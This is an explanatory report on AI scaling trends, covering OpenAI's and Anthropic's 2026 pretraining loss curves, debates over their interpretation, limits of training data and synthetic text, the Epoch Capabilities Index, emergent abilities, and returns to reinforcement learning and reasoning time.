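### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI published such figures on 22 November 2026, in Pachocki's essay. They cover 13 base models that it had trained since GPT-3.5. A base model is what pretraining produces, before post-training. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same held-out text from its codebase. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stood, but considered shared safety measures urgent enough to justify the disclosure. The essay proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

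overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's approximate values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Those for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Anthropic's response. The last column converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the true next token (the geometric mean, e^(−loss)).

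| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model with the mathematics results | 0.76 | 47% |

All of these values are far below 1.69, the floor in the Chinchilla formula. They don't contradict the formula, because its floor was estimated for a particular collection of text and tokenizer. Code has a lower floor because its fixed syntax and repeated names make it more predictable than ordinary prose.

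Zvi Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, scored close to GPT-4, which was almost three years older. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. The people who saw a plateau were right in the narrow sense that most of OpenAI's base models had hardly improved.

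Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.5 reached about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and GPT-6.2 Astra's was far lower. The forum user gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that Astra, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. If gw is right, Astra's loss is about 0.76. The chart also includes a newer internal model with a lower loss than Astra's.

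Cotra and Denain, writing for METR with Tom Cunningham on 24 November, fitted two joined straight lines to the series, excluding the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At the faster rate, loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, slightly more than the entire fall of 0.114 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5.

The factor of seven is uncertain because the fit estimates the date of the bend and both slopes from only about a dozen points. METR later gave a range of four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The earlier slope also averages over an uneven period. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by 0.08 in loss, slightly more than the fitted line falls in the three years before the bend.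 After GPT-4, loss was almost flat across most of OpenAI's models.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than the others and scores well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on overall capability.

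Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading of this curve, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, although the change is less clear than at OpenAI. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. Anthropic's curve is therefore stronger evidence against a general plateau in 2024 and 2025. If pretraining had reached a limit that applied to everyone, Anthropic's loss should have levelled off too.

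Each company measures loss on its own code, and one codebase may be more repetitive than the other, so a lower loss doesn't mean a better model. The companies also use different tokenizers. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared for this reason, but the tokenizer affects the slopes too. If one tokenizer cut the same code into 20% more tokens, the loss per token would be 17% lower and would also fall 17% more slowly, even though the model had improved just as much. It is safest to compare the direction of each curve and when it steepens.

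### Whether the bend is real

Several critics have asked whether OpenAI's curve reflects a change in how the company measured loss. Don't Worry About the Vase raises one concern about the tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has about 100,000 possible tokens, and GPT-4o moved to o200k, which has about 200,000. The published values may not correct for this change. A larger vocabulary usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the average loss per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look slightly worse than it was, so the switch could hide some progress around 2024, but it could not cause a sharp fall in 2026.

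A second change of tokenizer in 2026 could lower the loss from 0.88 to 0.76 without the models predicting code any better, but only if the new tokenizer cut the same code into about 16% more tokens. That would make the models slower and more expensive to run, whereas companies normally change tokenizers to make them faster and cheaper.

OpenAI admits that the test set is small, which makes each loss figure a less certain estimate of the model's performance on code in general. Differences between models are more reliable than the figures themselves, because every model was tested on the same sample and unusually easy code would be easy for all of them. A more serious problem than random error is that a small set from a single company can be unrepresentative in ways that favour newer models.

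Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One of his criticisms is that newer models train on a larger share of code, so they could improve at predicting code without improving at predicting text in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact but accepts that it might be.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this criticism on 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. They were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of their base models on web text, code and miscellaneous text, using three datasets for each, and corrected for differences between tokenizers. All the text was newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and Ivanov concluded that using code rather than other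 text makes little difference. Losses on individual datasets also correlated, but not always as strongly.

This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't remove it. A model with a trillion parameters usually predicts everything better than one with 8 billion, so differences in size alone would produce much of the correlation. A gradual shift towards code within one company's models could still bend a curve measured on code. OpenAI's test set also comes from a single codebase, and losses on single datasets agreed less well. The objection would be much weaker if OpenAI published the same curve for ordinary prose, which it could do without training a new model.

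The test set could also distort the results if OpenAI's own models wrote part of the code. Later models trained on similar output might predict that code unusually well, which would lower their loss without making them better at predicting human work. Anthropic's series could have the same fault, since Anthropic also tests on its own code. A test set of human-written text, produced after all the models had finished training, would avoid the problem.

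The bend also does not clearly appear in tests of ability. METR finds no change of trend at that date in the Epoch Capabilities Index or in its own capability index. If pretraining suddenly began to improve seven times as fast, one might expect both indexes to show some effect. In a research note of 5 December, the METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest a reason why the indexes do not. Models also vary in how well they use additional output tokens, such as those spent on reasoning, and better use of these tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. If OpenAI's earlier progress came mainly from better use of tokens and its later progress mainly from pretraining, the indexes could rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then fell. Techkoll stresses that METR offers this only as a possible explanation, in a type of note that METR reviews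 less thoroughly than its reports.

The artefacts could affect the size of the bend, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. On the same test set, the loss of OpenAI's models changed little for almost three years, then fell over several successive models. The trend for Anthropic's models, measured on different code, also steepened in 2026.

### A delayed scale-up

Even if the bend is real, pretraining research may not have become faster. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information about OpenAI already explains most of the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In this account, OpenAI solved its problems with large training runs, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and used the chips it had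 bought in the meantime. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave time for further runs, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest ones take three to four months. gw does not claim to be certain of this account, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

The long-run average supports this view. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the autumn of 2026, when it was about 0.76. That is about 0.04 a year, twice METR's rate for the earlier period and about a quarter of its rate for 2026. If a company stalled and then caught up, its loss would stay flat and then fall steeply, even if the methods available to it had improved steadily throughout.

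The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in about five months at METR's faster rate, or in one and a half to two years at the long-run average. OpenAI's unreleased model already has a loss some way below Astra's, which slightly favours the faster rate, although this improvement could still be part of the catch-up. Pachocki also thinks another wave of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Because a company can catch up only once, figures from 2027 will distinguish the two explanations much better than anything available now.

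Anthropic's curve fits well with the explanation that OpenAI delayed its scale-up. Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was flat, and its bend in 2026 is less clear than OpenAI's. But OpenAI catching up would not explain why Anthropic's loss also began to fall faster. Both companies may have gained from new hardware or from AI models that help with research, and we can't tell which from the curves alone.

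### What the curves say about scaling laws

Both series have time on the horizontal axis, where a scaling law would have compute. Raschka takes OpenAI's figures as support for the view that pretraining is not plateauing, but would still like to see them plotted against training FLOP. The recipe also changed, because OpenAI had years between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra to improve the architecture, the data and the training algorithm.

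Applying the 2022 Chinchilla fit to GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 gives an estimate of the loss floor that is too high. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. On the Chinchilla fit, a tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, so GPT-4's reducible loss would be about 0.11 and the floor about 0.80. OpenAI's later models have gone below 0.80, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong. The exponent may be different for code, GPT-4.5's training run may have been less effective than it should have been, or the change of tokenizer may have made its improvement look smaller than it was.

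The unknown floor causes a larger problem. The table shows how much more compute GPT-4's recipe would have needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76, assuming the exponent of 0.155 from the 2022 fit.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before and after | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 → 0.26 | 19 times |
| 0.60 | 0.31 → 0.16 | 71 times |
| 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 3,200 times |

All three rows fit the same two measurements. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, Grok 4, used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. That much more compute could account for the whole improvement without any change in methods if the floor is 0.50, but better methods must account for most of it if the floor is 0.70. Anthropic's figures suggest that methods matter a great deal, since most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, under five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

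The curves show that pretraining can still produce better predictors of text, contrary to the strongest form of the plateau claim. At both companies, the newest models have lower losses than any earlier ones, and there is no sign of a floor. But loss could fall over time under a steep scaling law, a shallow one, or steadily improving methods with little growth in compute. To measure an exponent, a company would have to publish losses and compute for models of several sizes trained with one recipe. OpenAI and Anthropic probably have such data, because they need it to plan their large runs.

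### How much text is left

A limited supply of text could still cause a plateau later. Sutskever argued at a research conference in December 2024 that compute keeps growing but training data does not, because there is only one internet. He compared the data to a fossil fuel.

The most widely used estimate of the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024). It puts the effective stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This counts only text good enough for training and allows for several passes over it. The paper projects that developers will use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

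Reported training sets are smaller than that, but they have grown quickly. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. How soon the stock runs out depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. The table shows the tokens required at the Chinchilla ratio of 20 per parameter and at 200 per parameter, which gives a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

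| Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens at 20 per parameter | Tokens at 200 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 183 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 577 trillion |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would use all 300 trillion tokens. If frontier runs start from 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 and grow fivefold a year, they would reach that size about three and a half years later, in 2030. At 200 tokens per parameter, the limit is about 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which they would reach around the end of 2028. Uncertainty about the size of the stock shifts each date by about a year and a half either way. The shortage could begin earlier for some developers, because no company can use all public text. Some of it is behind paywalls or belongs to owners who refuse permission.

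Developers also have data that this estimate leaves out, including private text, images, audio and video. Epoch AI's study of scaling through 2030 counted these other media and estimated that the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens would be available by then. The range is wide largely because nobody knows how much a language model can learn from video. The lower end would still be enough for a Chinchilla-style run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI considers feasible in 2030 given expected chips and electricity. Text and hardware could therefore start to limit training at around the same time.

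### What synthetic text adds

Developers can also train on synthetic text, which a model writes, often by rephrasing existing pages. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini, Seto and colleagues had a model rephrase noisy web pages in styles such as an encyclopedia article or a list of questions and answers, then trained new models on a mix of the original and rephrased pages. They report that this made pretraining about three times faster. The new models were small by frontier standards and the original pages were noisy, so the result does not show how much a company training larger models on well-filtered data would gain.

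Rewriting also makes repeated training data more useful. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot tested this for its Kimi K2 model in 2025. It trained one version on the same encyclopedia text ten times, and another once on each of ten rephrasings. The first answered about 24% of SimpleQA questions correctly and the second about 29%. Both versions were trained on the same facts, so the gain must have come from the more varied wording.

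Rephrasing cannot give a model facts that were missing from the original text, but synthetic text can add information when something outside the model checks it. If a model writes many solutions to a programming problem and a computer runs them all, the ones that pass provide information about which programs work that the model may not have had. This works best for code and mathematics, where checking is easy and reliable. It helps much less with history or medicine, where a false sentence can look as plausible as a true one.

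Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained on unchecked text from earlier models, generation after generation, gradually lose the rarer patterns in the original data, which they called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that collapse does not occur if developers keep the original human text and add the synthetic text to it. Developers normally keep their human text, so the second experiment is closer to what they do.

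Synthetic text has extended the supply of training text, most clearly for code and mathematics, but it also makes training compute harder to count. The compute used to write and check the text is usually not part of the final training run, so when a model seems to reach a low loss with little compute, part of the reason may be this earlier work. The published loss curves do not separate the effect of synthetic text from that of other changes to the training recipe. Both companies also test on code, so their curves show progress in an area where synthetic text helps most. If human text runs short, loss on ordinary prose might level off first, while loss on code is still falling.

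## From prediction loss to general capability

The loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic show that the companies' models keep getting better at predicting text. Forecasters want to know what the models will be able to do. To get from compute to general capability, they have to assume three things:

1. More training compute lowers loss.
2. Lower loss makes a model more capable.
3. The improvement extends to many unlike tasks, including ones the developer did not train for.

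The evidence is strongest for the link between compute and loss. This link holds over many orders of magnitude when the training recipe is fixed, although no company has published such a test at frontier scale. Lower loss usually brings more capability, but much less regularly, and models have become far more capable with almost no change in loss. Testing how loss relates to general capability requires a way to measure general capability.

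### The Epoch Capabilities Index

According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative benchmark in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) compares them through other models. Suppose models A and B were run on an easy benchmark, and models B and C on a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, so A and C can be compared without a shared benchmark.

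*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the statistical method, item response theory, which puts models and benchmarks on one scale. Designers of school and university exams use it for the same purpose. In its simplest form, the predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A program chooses the values for all models and benchmarks together, so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1, the formula gives these scores:

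| Model's capability | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Ten points of capability add 23 percentage points to a benchmark score in the middle of the range but only 7 near the top. The formula therefore allows for saturation, as long as stronger models also take harder tests. GPT-5 mini, with a medium amount of thinking time, had an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on a mock mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark.

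An ECI value has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. The scale is linear in the sense that a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

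Two analyses by Epoch AI show that progress on the ECI sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. In one, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, while the rate for models without reasoning training was 6 points a year. In the other, Epoch AI dated the change to April 2024, with about 8 points a year before it and 15 after, and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Ivanov cites 16.6 points a year as Epoch AI's trend for the frontier.

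At the launch-time exchange rate, 14 points a year would multiply the time horizon by about seven each year.

In early December 2026, the record was Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, which Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published by Epoch AI on 17 November, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record. If scores had risen by 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's 137, they would have reached only 167 by then.

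### What an index inherits from its tests

An index can only measure what its benchmarks measure. Benchmarks are easiest to build for tasks with clear answers, such as mathematics and programming, and developers train their models on similar tasks. If models improve mainly on the tasks the benchmarks cover, the index will rise faster than general ability. Other measures built from similar tasks would rise with it, so their agreement is weaker evidence of general improvement than it seems.

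The distances between models are also less certain than their order. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built a separate quality scale from 4,605 benchmark scores to measure how fast the price of AI was falling. Zhu then removed benchmarks that showed signs of contamination, meaning their questions may have been in models' training data. The order of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the old and new rankings. But the distances changed enough to shift the estimated annual fall in price by 0.49 log points, compared with a main estimate of 0.73.

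That result concerns Zhu's scale, but the ECI uses similar methods. It suggests that the ECI ranks pairs of models fairly reliably, but measures how fast frontier models are improving less reliably. Small differences between models are also uncertain. For example, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 156 to 161.

### Models with equal loss

The best evidence that loss determines ability comes from experiments that keep the training data the same. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025) compared many models' loss on ordinary text with their loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same data fell close to a single curve. Changing the model's size or the training algorithm's settings hardly moved them off it. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a very different architecture, made little difference.

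When the team changed the training data, the curve relating loss to ability shifted. Two models trained on different text can therefore have the same loss on a given text but different abilities. For example, a model trained on more worked mathematics might be better at mathematics than another model with the same loss on web pages. This matters for frontier models because companies change their training data with almost every model.

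Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found the same regularity in test scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* compares models of different sizes trained on different amounts of text from the same collection. A small model trained on more text and a larger one trained on less scored about the same if they had reached the same loss.

Neither experiment shows that low loss is necessary for ability. Ivanov gives an extreme counterexample, a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some text that occurs, yet it could be as capable as any other model. oaoage reports Anthropic's warning that measured loss also depends partly on how a company organises training and formats the test.

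In the study of 19 open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov also tested how well loss predicts the ECI. A linear formula using only the base model's loss and the release date accounted for 90% of the variation in the models' scores. At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the progress occurred without any improvement in loss.

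The formula uses release date as a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months, including reinforcement learning, distillation and training aimed at benchmarks, so it can't separate their effects. The wide range of model sizes also makes a high correlation easier to get. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily applies to closed frontier models.

### Individual tasks are less predictable

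Steady average improvement can hide very uneven results on individual tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, went up and down, got worse or showed no clear trend. Changing the text used to measure loss could even reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

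Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and much of the irregularity in the models' test scores comes from their small size. Models this small score near chance on hard multiple-choice tests, so their results are mostly noise. A larger model might improve on the same tests in an orderly way. But noise doesn't explain why scores clearly got worse on some tasks.

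Gadre's team had reached a more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. The team used the loss to predict larger models' average error on 17 tasks, and the predictions were accurate. They chose those tasks because a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance on each, and averaging across tasks cancels much of the noise. The two papers are therefore compatible, since the average across suitable tasks can be predicted fairly well even if a particular task chosen in advance will probably behave irregularly.

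The loss figures from OpenAI have the same problem. Pachocki links particular ranges of loss to new abilities, but these links are known only in retrospect. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Some abilities seem to be absent in small models and then appear abruptly in larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and defined an ability as emergent if it is present in larger models but not in smaller ones. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly do multi-digit arithmetic, and accuracy rose well above zero at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Forecasters could not predict such jumps from the results of smaller models.

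Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps mostly come from the scoring method. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
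|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole answer | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |

As language models get larger, their accuracy per token improves steadily, but their score for whole answers stays near zero and then climbs steeply. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that over 92% of the apparent jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. With a score that gives partial credit, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. More test questions showed that even the small models did better than chance.

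The reply explains many of the jumps, but people who use a model often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and a program with one wrong token may not run. For these tasks, the strict score measures the ability that matters, so the practical change is still abrupt even when the underlying curve is smooth.

The scoring rule does not explain every case. Du and colleagues found that scores on several tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, stayed near chance until loss on their text fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The pattern remained when they switched to a continuous score. Results on multiple-choice tests also depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. A model can give more probability to the right answer as it grows and still choose a wrong one, if the probability of that option grows faster.

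An ability can therefore appear suddenly even when loss falls smoothly. Forecasters can sometimes predict the jump by tracking a finer measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They have to choose that measure before the jump, because a smooth measure found afterwards only explains what happened.

### Fitting accuracy to compute directly

Forecasters often work in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to accuracy, and errors in the first step carry over into the second. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) skip the intermediate step in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. For a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, they fit

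−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is accuracy, adjusted so that random guessing scores zero, C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The team tested the formula on models of up to 17 billion parameters trained on up to 350 billion tokens. It predicted the accuracy of larger models on several popular benchmarks better than the two-step method did.

The formula also shows how a smooth law can produce an apparent jump. The table uses an invented benchmark with α = 0.2, on which the smallest model scores 0.1%.

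| Compute, relative to the smallest model | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted accuracy | 0.1% | 1.2% | 6% | 17% | 33% | 50% |

After a hundredfold increase in compute, the benchmark would still look almost impossible. A further thousandfold increase would raise accuracy to 50% under the same scaling law. A test with a few hundred questions could hardly distinguish 0.1% accuracy from zero, so a forecaster with only the smallest models would have little data to fit a curve to.

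*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits benchmark scores directly to pretraining compute for large commercial models and extrapolates to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the trend. This is useful evidence against the view that GPT-4.5 performed worse than expected for its size. But the models were trained with different methods, and later models benefit from better ones, so some of the improvement that the fit associates with compute comes from better methods. The article also notes that GPT-4o and a 2024 Claude Sonnet model matched or beat GPT-4 at a quarter to an eighth of its size.

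### GPT-4o and o3

Reinforcement learning most clearly breaks the link between loss and capability. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models with almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, which answers without extended reasoning. oaoage gives their scores on AECI, Anthropic's slightly different version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
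| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points on one index and 18 on the other, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored about 10 points below it. The 90% ECI intervals of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 do not overlap, so uncertainty in the index does not explain these differences.

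Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 show a smaller version of the same effect. They had about the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. That training also taught o3 to reason at length, so it used more compute for each answer. Neither change can show up in the base model's loss. According to overfeed.news's summary of OpenAI's position, reasoning before an answer does not reduce a model's perplexity.

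The comparison shows that loss alone can't rank models that differ in their later training. A forecaster therefore also has to know how capability responds to compute spent on reinforcement learning and on thinking. The comparison doesn't show that pretraining has become unimportant, since GPT-4.5 gained 9 or 10 points over GPT-4o without any reasoning training, and all of the reasoning models start from a large pretrained base.

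### Returns to reinforcement learning

The most detailed public study is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a recipe called ScaleRL. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one hour's work by one data-centre chip. The models practised mathematics problems, and the team measured the share of attempts they got right on similar problems kept out of training. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

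R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning. A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With an invented starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 60%, an M of 10,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1, the formula gives:

| GPU-hours | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
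|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 24% | 40% | 56% | 60% |

The first two tenfold increases in the table each add 16 points, and the third adds 3. The middle of the curve resembles the steady gain per doubling that Microsoft AI reported in 2026 for MAI-Thinking-1, so a developer who saw only that part could easily expect the gains to continue. The curve has a ceiling, whereas the pretraining laws have a minimum loss, which leaves unclear how much ability remains to be gained.

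The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and the rest of the run followed the prediction closely. The team also found that some changes to the recipe only make training faster, while others raise the ceiling. For instance, using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

A larger base model also had a higher ceiling. It passed the final score of an 8-billion-parameter model using about a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. This suggests that pretraining and reinforcement learning make each other more effective, so a developer who neglects one may eventually get little from the other. But the study covers only a few models, and its main results are for mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

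*How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate, based on charts OpenAI published for o1 in 2024. On a mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised it from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning was therefore about half as effective on a logarithmic scale, and using it to go from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times the compute.

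Companies could afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning at first because they spent so little on it compared with pretraining. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole budget much larger. On this view, part of the rapid progress since 2024 came from a one-time opportunity. But Ord's estimate depends on one early model and one benchmark, and newer recipes may do better.

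### Thinking time

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord divides the advantage of reasoning models over earlier ones into two parts. The first remains when a reasoning model writes no more than an ordinary model would, and the second appears only when it writes a longer chain of reasoning. Longer reasoning accounted for most of the gain on each of three mathematics and science benchmarks.

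The distinction matters because a developer pays for training once, while thinking time adds to the cost of every answer. If most gains come from thinking time, the strongest performance will remain expensive to use, and giving every user ten times as much thinking time will require about ten times as many chips.

Prices support this concern. Zhu found that the price of a token, adjusted for model quality, fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. But the price buyers paid for a completed task stopped falling over the period Zhu could measure, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell.

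But Ord's division of the gain between training and thinking understates the importance of reinforcement learning. A model without reasoning training usually gains little from writing 10,000 more tokens, since it tends to repeat itself or fails to notice its mistakes. Reinforcement learning teaches it to use the extra text productively. Part of the gain therefore comes from training and thinking in combination, and can't be assigned to either one alone. Ord does establish that the benefit of the training largely disappears without the extra thinking.

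### Why the indices did not bend with loss

In its research note of 5 December 2026, METR used the same idea to explain why OpenAI's loss departed from its trend early that year while the ECI and METR's own index stayed on theirs. According to Techkoll, both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so their scores combine the quality of the base model with skill in using extra tokens. OpenAI's models have differed in the balance between these two factors.

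The scores of OpenAI's models fit this suggestion fairly well. The table combines the company's published losses with scores from Epoch AI. The GPT-6.2 Astra score comes from Epoch AI's November reports, and Astra's loss of about 0.76 is gw's inference.

| From | To | Change in loss | Change in ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | almost none | +27 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | −0.03 | +9 |
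| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | about −0.03 | +5 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | about −0.12 | about +15 |

Until the end of 2025, OpenAI's models gained 27 points on the index with almost no improvement in loss, so nearly all of the gain must have come from better use of tokens and training after pretraining. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, loss fell about as much as it had between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the score rose no more than it had then, so little of the rise is left to attribute to further progress in using tokens. The index could have kept rising at a steady rate if pretraining became the main source of progress just as the other source slowed.

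Such a coincidence is possible, but the first few months have a simpler explanation. A gain of 5 points has an uncertainty of about 3 points either way, so a change of slope could hardly have been visible in an index so soon. The last row of the table suggests that the index may since have started to rise faster, because 15 points in less than seven months is nearly twice the trend of 14 a year. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores as it adds benchmarks, so figures from September and November may not match exactly. Scores for a few more models should show whether the slope has changed.

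nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers another reason to look at each company separately. The slope of the ECI frontier doubled in 2024 mainly because OpenAI's models sped up. Anthropic's sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If both changes came from large-scale reasoning training, which Anthropic adopted later, then each company had one acceleration and the industry as a whole has not accelerated twice. Others attribute the later change to AI agents that help with AI development. Techkoll reports a statement by Anthropic's Kaplan that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capability a great deal with almost no change in loss. That fits nostalgebraist's explanation but does not rule out a contribution from agents.

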